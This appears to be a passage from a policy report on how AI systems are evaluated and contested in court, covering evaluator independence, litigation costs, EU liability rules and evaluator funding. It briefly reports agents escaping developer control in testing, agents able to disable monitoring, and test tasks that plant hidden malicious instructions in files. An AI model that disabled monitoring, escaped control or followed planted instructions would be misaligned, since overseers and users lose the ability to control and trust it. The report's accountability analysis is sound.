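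Neither reason justifies hiding everything that embarrasses a company. If one developer published evidence that its monitoring system fails, others could use it to fix their own. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, which rarely include enough detail for them to copy that work. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, also wants evaluators to publish their evidence so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. Otherwise, a company could hire a lenient evaluator without anyone knowing. She concedes that METR didn't publish its prompts or code from that investigation.

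How much a clean report should reassure readers depends on how strict the evaluator is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw. A strict evaluator would find the flaw 80% of the time and a lenient one 20% of the time, and neither ever reports a flaw that isn't there. A clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to about 17% if it comes from the strict evaluator, but only to about 44% if it comes from the lenient one. If the company chooses the evaluator and readers can't tell which kind it is, they should give a clean report little weight, even if the evaluator was strict.

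Using several evaluators, as the Forum has called for, would help with secrecy as well as leniency. A second organisation could examine the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report and say whether it reached the same conclusion, without publishing trade secrets. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. But if Anthropic also chose the second evaluator, readers would have some of the same doubts about both.

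Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners have a legal right to stay, but SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR can still do damage by leaving, since Anthropic would have to explain why its evaluators had gone.

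## Contesting an AI system in court

METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it, but a court can order a company to hand over records. Before a judge will do that, someone has to discover that an automated system affected them, find a lawyer and present a plausible case. They may then need an expert to interpret the records, and in some countries they risk paying the other side's costs if they lose. The best-documented cases concern software much simpler than today's AI models.

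### Finding out how the decision was made

In 2011 Idaho cut the care budget of K.W., a 30-year-old man with severe epilepsy, by more than $20,000. Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes, funded the budget. Courthouse News reported that the state's own hearing officer saw only two options for K.W., an adequate budget or an institution that would cost the state more.

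K.W. knew that his budget had shrunk but not why. Richard Eppink, legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, a nonprofit that brings civil rights cases, told the ACLU that the case began when many people contacted him about cuts to their assistance. The state refused to reveal the formula behind the cuts, calling it a trade secret. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court then stopped the cuts and made the state publish the formula. Eppink said that the state had thrown out two-thirds of its records because of errors before building the formula. The court struck the formula down in March 2016.

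The ACLU represented about 4,000 people. The ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* estimates that the order restored about $30 million of assistance a year, or about $7,500 per person. Hardly anyone could have paid on their own for four years of litigation to recover that amount. The plaintiffs' lawyers listed in *K.W. by D.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2023) came from the ACLU, a Boise firm and a large commercial firm.

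In 2023, more than a decade after the Idaho Medicaid lawsuit began, a judge ruled that the state must either give people who appeal against their budgets the manual for its assessment tool or find another supplier (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*).

### Winning without the source code

Houston's school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and dismissed some teachers with low ratings. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union with more than 6,100 members, sued in 2014. According to *Houston Teachers Sue District Over 'Value Added'* (Sawchuk, 2014), the union objected that the method was secret and put some groups of teachers at risk of lower scores.

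SAS, the company behind EVAAS, treated its equations and source code as trade secrets. The district didn't audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own, according to Midpage, a legal research service. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

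In May 2017 a judge rejected most of the union's claims but let one continue. Under the US constitution, a public employer must give employees with a right to their jobs a fair chance to contest a dismissal. Teachers could not contest a score that nobody outside SAS could check. The judge reasoned that a court could protect SAS's secrets and still stop the district from dismissing people based on secret scores. The union therefore didn't have to prove that any score was wrong, which would have been much more expensive.

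The district settled that October. It agreed to stop using "unverifiable" scores to dismiss teachers, Education Week (2017) reported. It also paid the union's Texas parent body $237,000 for legal fees and expenses, according to the AFT, the national union. That comes to about $39 per Houston member, but one teacher would probably need several years to save the full amount. Houston's result is not typical. Unions filed more than a dozen such suits around that time, and courts rejected similar challenges in Florida and Tennessee.

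A private employer usually doesn't have to give a rejected applicant such an explanation. American discrimination law can help because applicants may use statistics to show that a tool disadvantages a protected group, without having to explain how the tool works, but they still need data about other applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday, saying that more than 100 employers using its recruitment software had turned him down. In May 2025 a federal judge provisionally allowed him to bring an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40 too, which spreads the cost of obtaining and analysing the data.

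### Paying someone to read the code

Sometimes a claim depends on how the software works. In *State v. Pickett*, New Jersey prosecutors used results from TrueAllele to accuse Corey Pickett of murder. The program estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Pickett's public defenders wanted experts to examine its source code. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, offered to let them read the code under supervision and take handwritten notes, provided they accepted liability for $1 million if it leaked.

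Cybergenetics also argued that reading all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years. At $200 an hour, that would cost $3.4 million. But a reviewer would normally concentrate on the parts most likely to affect the result, and 200 hours of that work would cost $40,000. In February 2021 an appeals court ordered access to the code under a protective order, which limits what experts may do with secret material. The court noted that outside reviewers had found faults in two similar programs.

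The state paid for Pickett's lawyers, and American courts can fund experts for defendants who can't afford them. Civil claimants have no general right to either kind of funding. An expert would also learn less from the source code of a large AI model, whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights. The expert would need to run the model, perhaps thousands of times, and might have to recreate a version that the company has since replaced.

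### Proving that the system caused the harm

K.W. and the Houston teachers knew which decision had hurt them, but cause is harder to prove when a system is one of many influences. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 teenagers with a certain history would harm themselves in a given year, and that using a chatbot raises the number to 15. The chatbot causes five of the 15 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular case is 33%.

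Civil courts in England and the United States generally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If each family had only these statistics, all 15 would lose, including the five with a good claim. A larger study would measure the risk more precisely but would not raise the 33% probability that the chatbot caused the harm in each case. Records of the teenager's conversations might raise it if they showed that the chatbot had suggested a method the teenager then used, but the company may hold the only complete copy.

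### When the law assumes that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had worked properly. Parliament dropped the requirement because it was burdensome and seemed unnecessary for ordinary machines.

During the same period, the Post Office used records from Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, to prosecute the people who ran its branches for theft and false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases involving Horizon, some brought by other authorities. Many blamed the software for the missing money, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. Lawyers for Seema Misra, who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, repeatedly asked for more of those records without success.

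In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants sued with money from a litigation funder, an investor that pays for a case in return for a share of the proceeds. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, which became important evidence. It settled for £57.75 million in December 2019, days before the judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. About £46 million, or 80%, went on legal costs and the funder's return, leaving about £12 million, or roughly £21,000 per claimant. Many claimants had lost their businesses or homes. The government later set up schemes to pay them more.

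An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of the Post Office Horizon convictions in 2024 but left in place the legal presumption that a computer was working correctly. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed that anyone who relies on a computer's output should first disclose the system's known faults. This would cost little, since a competent operator already keeps a list of them. The presumption is especially unsuitable for AI, because a model that is right 95% of the time may be working as its developer intended when it gives a wrong answer.

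### Two suits against AI developers

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. Taxpayers fund the case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists eight state lawyers besides the attorney general, and the state pays no filing fee.

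California could also demand evidence before it sued. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence, on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state obtained the higher figure within seven weeks, but not the underlying records. The complaint says OpenAI otherwise sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

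Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports published since the attack. California uses some of OpenAI's publications against it, including a report that the company's agents could disable monitoring. Such evidence costs a claimant almost nothing, but using it in court also makes it riskier for the next company that finds a fault to disclose it.

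The penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $400,000, about what METR's credits cost for six days of investigation. If the court counted each person OpenAI misled, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion.

Four nonprofits had filed a broader suit in the same court four days earlier. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them. The nonprofits have to pay their lawyers from donations or find a firm that will work for free or wait for payment.

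The advocacy groups suing five AI companies had no power to demand internal records before they filed. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups rely on documented cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The quotation shows that Altman took the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI is breaking the law now. The cyberattacks are better evidence, though not equally strong against all five companies.

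The nonprofits must also show they are entitled to sue. California's unfair competition law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property, so the nonprofits argue that AI risks forced them to divert resources from other work. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. If the case survives the early stages, the nonprofits could demand internal documents from all five companies, but would have to pay people to review them.

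States can save money by working together. When eight states sued OpenAI in October, they shared lawyers and large passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### Who pays when a claim fails

Rules about legal costs can determine whether a good claim reaches court. Suppose a rejected applicant could win $30,000, the case would cost the applicant $50,000, and the employer would spend $200,000 defending it. If the loser pays both sides' costs and p is the applicant's chance of winning, the applicant gains on average only if 30,000p > 250,000(1 − p), which means p must exceed 89%.

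| Who pays the costs | Applicant's result after winning | Applicant's result after losing | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own | −$20,000 | −$50,000 | Never worth suing |
| Loser pays both sides | +$30,000 | −$250,000 | 89% |
| Employer pays both sides if it loses; otherwise each pays its own | +$30,000 | −$50,000 | 63% |

American civil rights law usually works like the last row, which helped make the Idaho and Houston cases possible. But people who sue state or local governments for violating their constitutional rights can normally recover their lawyers' fees but not their experts' fees. If the applicant spent $20,000 of the $50,000 on an expert and could not recover it, the chance of winning needed would rise from 63% to 83%. This gap matters most in cases about software, where an expert may be essential.

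Ten applicants who shared the $50,000 in a collective action would need only a 17% chance of success, even if each side paid its own costs. Legal aid often can't fund such cases. Since 1996, American legal aid organisations that receive money from the main federal fund have been barred from class actions. They can help one person appeal a Medicaid cut, but they could not have brought the Idaho case for 4,000 people.

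### Europe's new rules of proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes it easier to prove that a product, including software and AI, is defective. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but they must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The law firm CMS reports that many respondents to the consultation before the reform saw this burden of proof as an obstacle.

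Claimants who present a plausible case can now ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of damage.

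If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. If courts take "likely" to mean more than 50%, this rule will change little in Ireland, where that is already the civil standard. It could help claimants much more in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced.

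The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination or, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, purely financial loss. It could therefore help the family of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm, but not a rejected applicant, a dismissed teacher or someone whose benefits a formula has cut. It applies only to products placed on the market after the deadline, so people harmed by a model still in testing could not use it.

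Many countries will probably miss the deadline. In a count from around September, the law firm Reed Smith found that Croatia and Lithuania had adopted their laws, twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken only first steps, so at most eight of the 27 members had finished. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to finish in the autumn. Another firm, Faegre Drinker, found meaningful differences between the national drafts. If a country misses the deadline, claimants generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

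The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some discrimination claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets duties for companies and lets regulators fine them. It doesn't give the people those companies harm a right to compensation.

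### Would easier claims bring weak suits?

The law firm blog Inside Privacy expects the directive to increase the number of claims, and some of them will be bad. If a company had to spend $200,000 that it could not recover to search its records and defend a case, it would save money by settling for $50,000, even if the claim were baseless. Small developers would be especially vulnerable because they have less money to fight claims and fewer staff to search records.

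The seriousness of this problem depends on which cost the law reduces. If each side paid its own costs, cutting the applicant's from $50,000 to $5,000 would make a claim with a 17% chance of success worth bringing. If the law instead made a losing employer pay the applicant's costs, a claim would need a 63% chance, so the rule would mostly encourage strong claims. The directive leaves legal costs to national law, and in much of Europe the loser pays at least part of the winner's costs. This discourages speculative suits, but it also deters people with good claims and little money.

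Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government did not increase frivolous suits. This is mildly reassuring, but in those cases the government can investigate a claim and have it dismissed. In product cases, the judge has to screen out frivolous claims. The judge can keep the cost of disclosure low by ordering it in stages, starting with the record of the disputed decision, the list of known faults and the tests the company has already run. If these reveal nothing suspicious, the company never has to disclose its source code or give an expert access to the model.

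## Who evaluates AI systems now, and how far cost explains it

Brundage and colleagues count only a few private organisations that specialise in assessing the most advanced models, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. At first sight, this fits the idea that cost determines who checks AI systems, with rich organisations doing most of the checking and poorer ones doing more when someone else pays. But there would also be few evaluators if AI companies admitted only a few, or if nobody with power asked for more checks. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to look for cheap tests that nobody ran and for well-equipped organisations that could not run tests.

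### Who controls a test

An organisation can take part in a test without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes participation from control using the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence). One kind of power is design authority, which means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. The other is infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

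Access covers the terms on which others provide these resources, including how long they last and who can withdraw them. Adequacy covers rigour and local fit. A test that translates American exam questions into Kiswahili may be rigorous but reveal little about how Kenyans use a chatbot. An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, run and repeat the tests, and publish the results without anyone's approval.

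Adan and colleagues searched more than 200 sources for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025 and found twelve that met their criteria. Three researchers coded each project separately, then discussed disagreements until they agreed.

| Project | What it examined | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test (Kenya's part) | Harmful answers in ten languages | External | External | None |
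| Agent joint test (Kenya's part) | Fraud, data leaks and hacking | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| University of Barcelona | Fetal ultrasound in five countries | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science and truthfulness in six languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 tasks in 64 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
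| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| Qhala | Flaws in OpenAI's HealthBench | African-led | None used | Critique only |
| Rwandan review | Studies of AI in universities | African-led | None used | Analysis only |
| Lelapa AI | Its own small language model | African-led | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in two languages | African-led | African-led | High |
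| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five languages | African-led | African-led | High |

Teams that controlled only the design of an evaluation were never more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The result also depends on how they classify funding. They treat a foundation's grant as the evaluator's own resource, but not credits that a company can withdraw at will. Sunbird AI relied on a grant and Uhura on credits from OpenAI. Both kinds of support run out, but only OpenAI could have stopped the work early. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how the terms of support affect independence than about how the amount does.

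### Small bills and little control

Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients for the Barcelona study. Researchers in Spain trained the model and did all the analysis on a single consumer graphics card. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but none for design or analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African hospitals lacked the right combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority, and that hardware was not the barrier. The case therefore rules out computing costs as the explanation, but expertise also costs money, so staff costs could still have been a barrier.

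The SAfriSenti team, from South African universities, achieved high independence without outside funding. It used university computers and some paid cloud services, and asked volunteers who spoke the languages to help label more than 115,000 tweets. Their unpaid work saved the team much of the cost. At 20 seconds each, labelling every tweet by hand would take about 640 hours, although the team automated part of the work. Sunbird AI's study used about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors, which would cost $100 at $5 an hour.

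These were modest tests of narrow abilities. A team that can label tweets on a university computer can't necessarily afford thousands of long agent runs. Adan and colleagues also cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. AfroBench has a smaller version, made so that others could run it more cheaply, and IrokoBench relied on support from five short-term sources. Five projects, including Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti, benchmarked abilities, and none of them documented any computing power beyond the current project. Money seems to matter more for repeating such a test on every new model than for running it once.

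### When governments test together

If poverty explained Kenya's weak position, richer countries in the same exercises should have had more control. To check this, Adan and colleagues coded the role of every member in three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. The first, in November 2024, tested one model on existing benchmarks. The second, in February 2025, covered ten languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, tested agents. This gave them 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise. Seven are uninformative because the report on the first exercise names only the three institutes that led it.

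In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom did both in all three. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Although Canada is far richer than Kenya, it did similar work, translating and reviewing material in Cantonese and Farsi as Kenya did in Kiswahili. The records of the second exercise also show no model runs by the United States, France, South Korea or the EU's AI Office, though the last three ran models in the third exercise. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

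The third exercise also allows a rough estimate of what Kenya would have had to pay to run the tests itself. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some were requests to do something harmful. Others required the agent to read a file containing a hidden malicious instruction, or were vague enough that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on scams such as phishing and impersonation. Two models attempted the tasks with simulated tools, two other models marked the attempts, and people checked the marks. Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform.

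Running both models on all 158 tasks in Kiswahili would cost about $580 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run. Checking the 316 attempts would cost $1,580 if a reviewer earned $30 an hour and spent ten minutes on each. Kenya's reviewers therefore probably did the more expensive part of the work. One of the two models had public weights, so Kenya could run it without a company's permission. The way the institutes divided the work explains Kenya's role better than cost or refused access does.

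Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles, and a run that a report doesn't mention may still have happened. Having one institute run everything also makes sense because it keeps conditions the same across languages. But the others may not learn how to repeat the test, and Kenya has no documented right to reuse the material. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise.

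They also point out that the automated markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers have little or no control over the markers. India isn't a member of the network. But in the second exercise, which Japan helped to lead, the markers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese (18.9% of the time). Giving a country more authority therefore doesn't ensure that the tools will work in its language.

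### Cheap audits that nobody requires

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) makes a stronger case against the cost explanation. It found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 documented algorithms. A British government study in 2024 counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that neither cost nor technical difficulty explains the gap, because their own audits all used small teams and modest budgets. They think the systems go unchecked because nobody with power over them has to order or pay for a check.

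One of their audits examined a Latin American government's system for finding children at risk, which had assigned risk scores to 3.9 million children. Its developers had reported 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk. But the event it predicted, an official decision to separate a child from their family, was rare, happening to about 3 children in 1,000. The system flagged the 5% of children with the highest risk scores and caught 73% of the cases, so it would flag 5,000 of every 100,000 children, including 219 of the 300 who were separated. The auditors needed the government's records to discover this, but the calculations were simple. They delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

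Another audit used 2,874 patient records to examine Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when patients may deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were right 68% of the time for men and 39% for women. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for and published the audit.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard's other examples are a job-matching system, some rapid reviews during the pandemic and thirteen lighter assessments of tools such as crop maps and advice chatbots. They give no prices for this work. They attribute its low cost partly to the several hundred audits and assessments their organisation, Eticas, has already done, so a new evaluator would probably pay more. Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in persuading funders to require them. Even so, an audit that mainly involves analysing a few thousand records can't cost much compared with a national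 welfare system.

They describe the gap as a funding problem, but emphasize the lack of anyone who must pay for an audit more than its price. Their examples also show that access matters. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but was refused access. In Buenos Aires, court-ordered examinations of a facial recognition system found that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives the system was supposed to be limited to.

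A legal requirement doesn't guarantee compliance either. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered by New York City's law on hiring tools published the required audit. Requirements work better when people lose something by ignoring them. After medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, registrations on the main American database tripled within two years.

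### Tests that nobody has written

An organisation that wants to check an AI system may find that no suitable test exists. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, argue that this is normal in Latin America, where public institutions rely on suppliers' claims instead. In their example, a model trained on European or North American farm images might misidentify the pests on Colombian coffee plants. Its answers would still be plausible, so nobody would notice the errors without a test built from Colombian cases.

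Daniel and colleagues attribute the shortage to too few people having the right combination of skills. Testing whether a model can extract diagnoses from Mexican health records requires a doctor who knows the right answers, an engineer to write the scoring, a statistician to choose a representative sample and a developer to make the test run reliably. Few people can do all four jobs, so the doctors, lawyers and farm experts whose judgement matters most can't contribute. Daniel and colleagues claim that no amount of money for the technical work will help unless these experts can take part. They propose LatamBoard, a website where institutions can publish and share regional tests, and tools that would let experts write tests themselves.

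A grant can pay a doctor and an engineer to work together, so the claim about money goes too far. African teams have already combined such skills to build tests in dozens of languages. But they often started from English material, because translating an existing test is easier than deciding what a good answer looks like in another country. The cost of local tests is therefore mostly people's time.

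### Who publishes evaluations

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, energy use and the treatment of workers who label data. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

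The way the researchers collected sources exaggerates this gap. They searched for outside studies by subject, so the studies they found were bound to discuss it, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every subject it left out. They also excluded outside tests for dangers such as biological weapons. But developers' reporting on energy use and bias declined over time, even at companies that had once reported in detail. Meta, for example, described its bias tests thoroughly for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest. Meta could still afford the tests, so cost probably doesn't explain the change.

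Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who work for developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting on their environmental impact because it has become a "touchy subject". Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by testing the models themselves, but they can't measure how much electricity a company used or what it paid its data workers. Outsiders also concentrate on popular American and Chinese models, leaving many other models with little attention.

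### Permission to test the most advanced models

Governments and nonprofits are eager to test the most advanced AI models, so the argument that nobody wants the checks doesn't apply well to these models. The public also supports oversight. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans favored mandatory independent safety standards. But few of those who want the tests can compel developers to allow them. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. California has created an official status for independent evaluators but doesn't require any company to use one, and federal proposals are still pending. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

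The UK's AISI has recently lost some of the access that depended on that goodwill. In April 2026 it tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from pre-release testing. AISI was still able to do such work, because it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cited reports that AISI would not get new models from either company.

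The EU has also had to wait. Its cybersecurity agency was set to become the first EU body with access to Mythos in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the US government had opposed wider access on security grounds, so the decision wasn't entirely Anthropic's. The article also quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who suggested that Anthropic might want only the best testers and that the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity" compared with AISI. If so, past spending on expertise helps an evaluator obtain permission, although it did not protect AISI in September.

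A European Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would "ensure" it received access to Mythos if needed once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Few other evaluators could threaten to compel access. However, lack of access is mostly a problem for unreleased and restricted models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no case of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026.

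### Money, permission and demand

Money, permission and demand each explain a different part of this evidence. Demand here means somebody with power over a system requires a check and makes sure someone pays for it. The table gives a judgement of what would happen if only one of the three changed.

| Kind of system | More money for evaluators | Permission to look | An enforced requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
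| Welfare, hospital and recruitment systems in use | Some more audits, until owners refuse access | Few more audits, because hardly anyone is waiting to do them | Many more audits, at modest cost |
| Public chatbots and open models in less-studied languages | Many more tests, because money can pay local experts and reviewers | Little change, because anyone can already use the systems | More tests, but translated ones unless someone pays for local material |
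| The most advanced models before release | Deeper tests by evaluators who already have access | More tests by the few organisations equipped to run them | More tests, limited by the number of qualified evaluators |

Cost can become the main barrier once another barrier is removed, as it did for METR's investigators at OpenAI. Something similar may happen in Illinois in 2028, when its largest developers will all need qualified auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the people who work for AI companies. A small nonprofit could therefore be legally able to do the work but lose the staff it needs to a company that pays more.

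## Who pays the evaluators now

Most nonprofits that evaluate advanced AI depend on donations, often from a few large donors. Commercial evaluators depend on fees, usually from the companies whose systems they test. Both also rely on AI companies for resources that barely appear in their accounts, such as free access to models and a supply of experienced staff.

### Budgets and donors

The best figures come from tax returns and the organisations' own lists of donors. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* includes METR's 2024 return. Siviq, a website that summarises nonprofits' returns, has the return covering Transluce's first seven months. Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded AVERI to promote audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) gives AVERI's budget. Epoch AI, which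 created the FrontierMath benchmark, lists every donation of $70,000 or more. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, announced a round of funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

| Organisation | Money and staff | Main sources | What it accepts from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Raised $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million in 2024; about 35 staff in 2026 | Foundations and individual donors | Free tokens, but no cash |
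| Transluce | Raised $6.9 million and spent $1.7 million in 2024, with seven staff; later sought $11 million for one year | Donations, plus about 20% earned revenue | Early access to a model; AI companies also use its software |
| AVERI | Had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, towards $13 million for 14 staff over two years | Foundations, individuals and an insurer | Donations from employees below executive level |
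| Epoch AI | Received $22.7 million in October 2026 | Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker | Fees for benchmarks, evaluations and research |
| FAR.AI | Raised more than $30 million | Several funders | Fees, up to 10% of its revenue |
| Apollo Research | Announced its first private investment in January 2026 | Client fees, investors and some philanthropy | Fees at market rates |
| Accenture | Expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Its own money and Anthropic's | Fees from Anthropic |

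METR had $5.4 million left at the end of 2024, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding programme based at the conference organisation TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AISI. It also earns a little from advising the EU's AI Office. METR's funding page doesn't give the size of each donation, so it doesn't show how far METR depends on any one donor.

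METR has become stricter about whose money it takes. In an appeal from around 2025, its founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from AI companies' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations from any employee of a frontier AI company. AVERI still accepts them. Its donors also include the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems and writes standards that auditors could check, so it stands to gain if more companies buy audits.

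An organisation's budget can be a poor measure of how much testing it does. In its appeal for $11 million, Transluce planned to spend 60% on expanding its research and 15% on evaluating new models and urgent public risks, such as those to children and mental health. Even if it raised the full amount, these evaluations would receive only $1.65 million.

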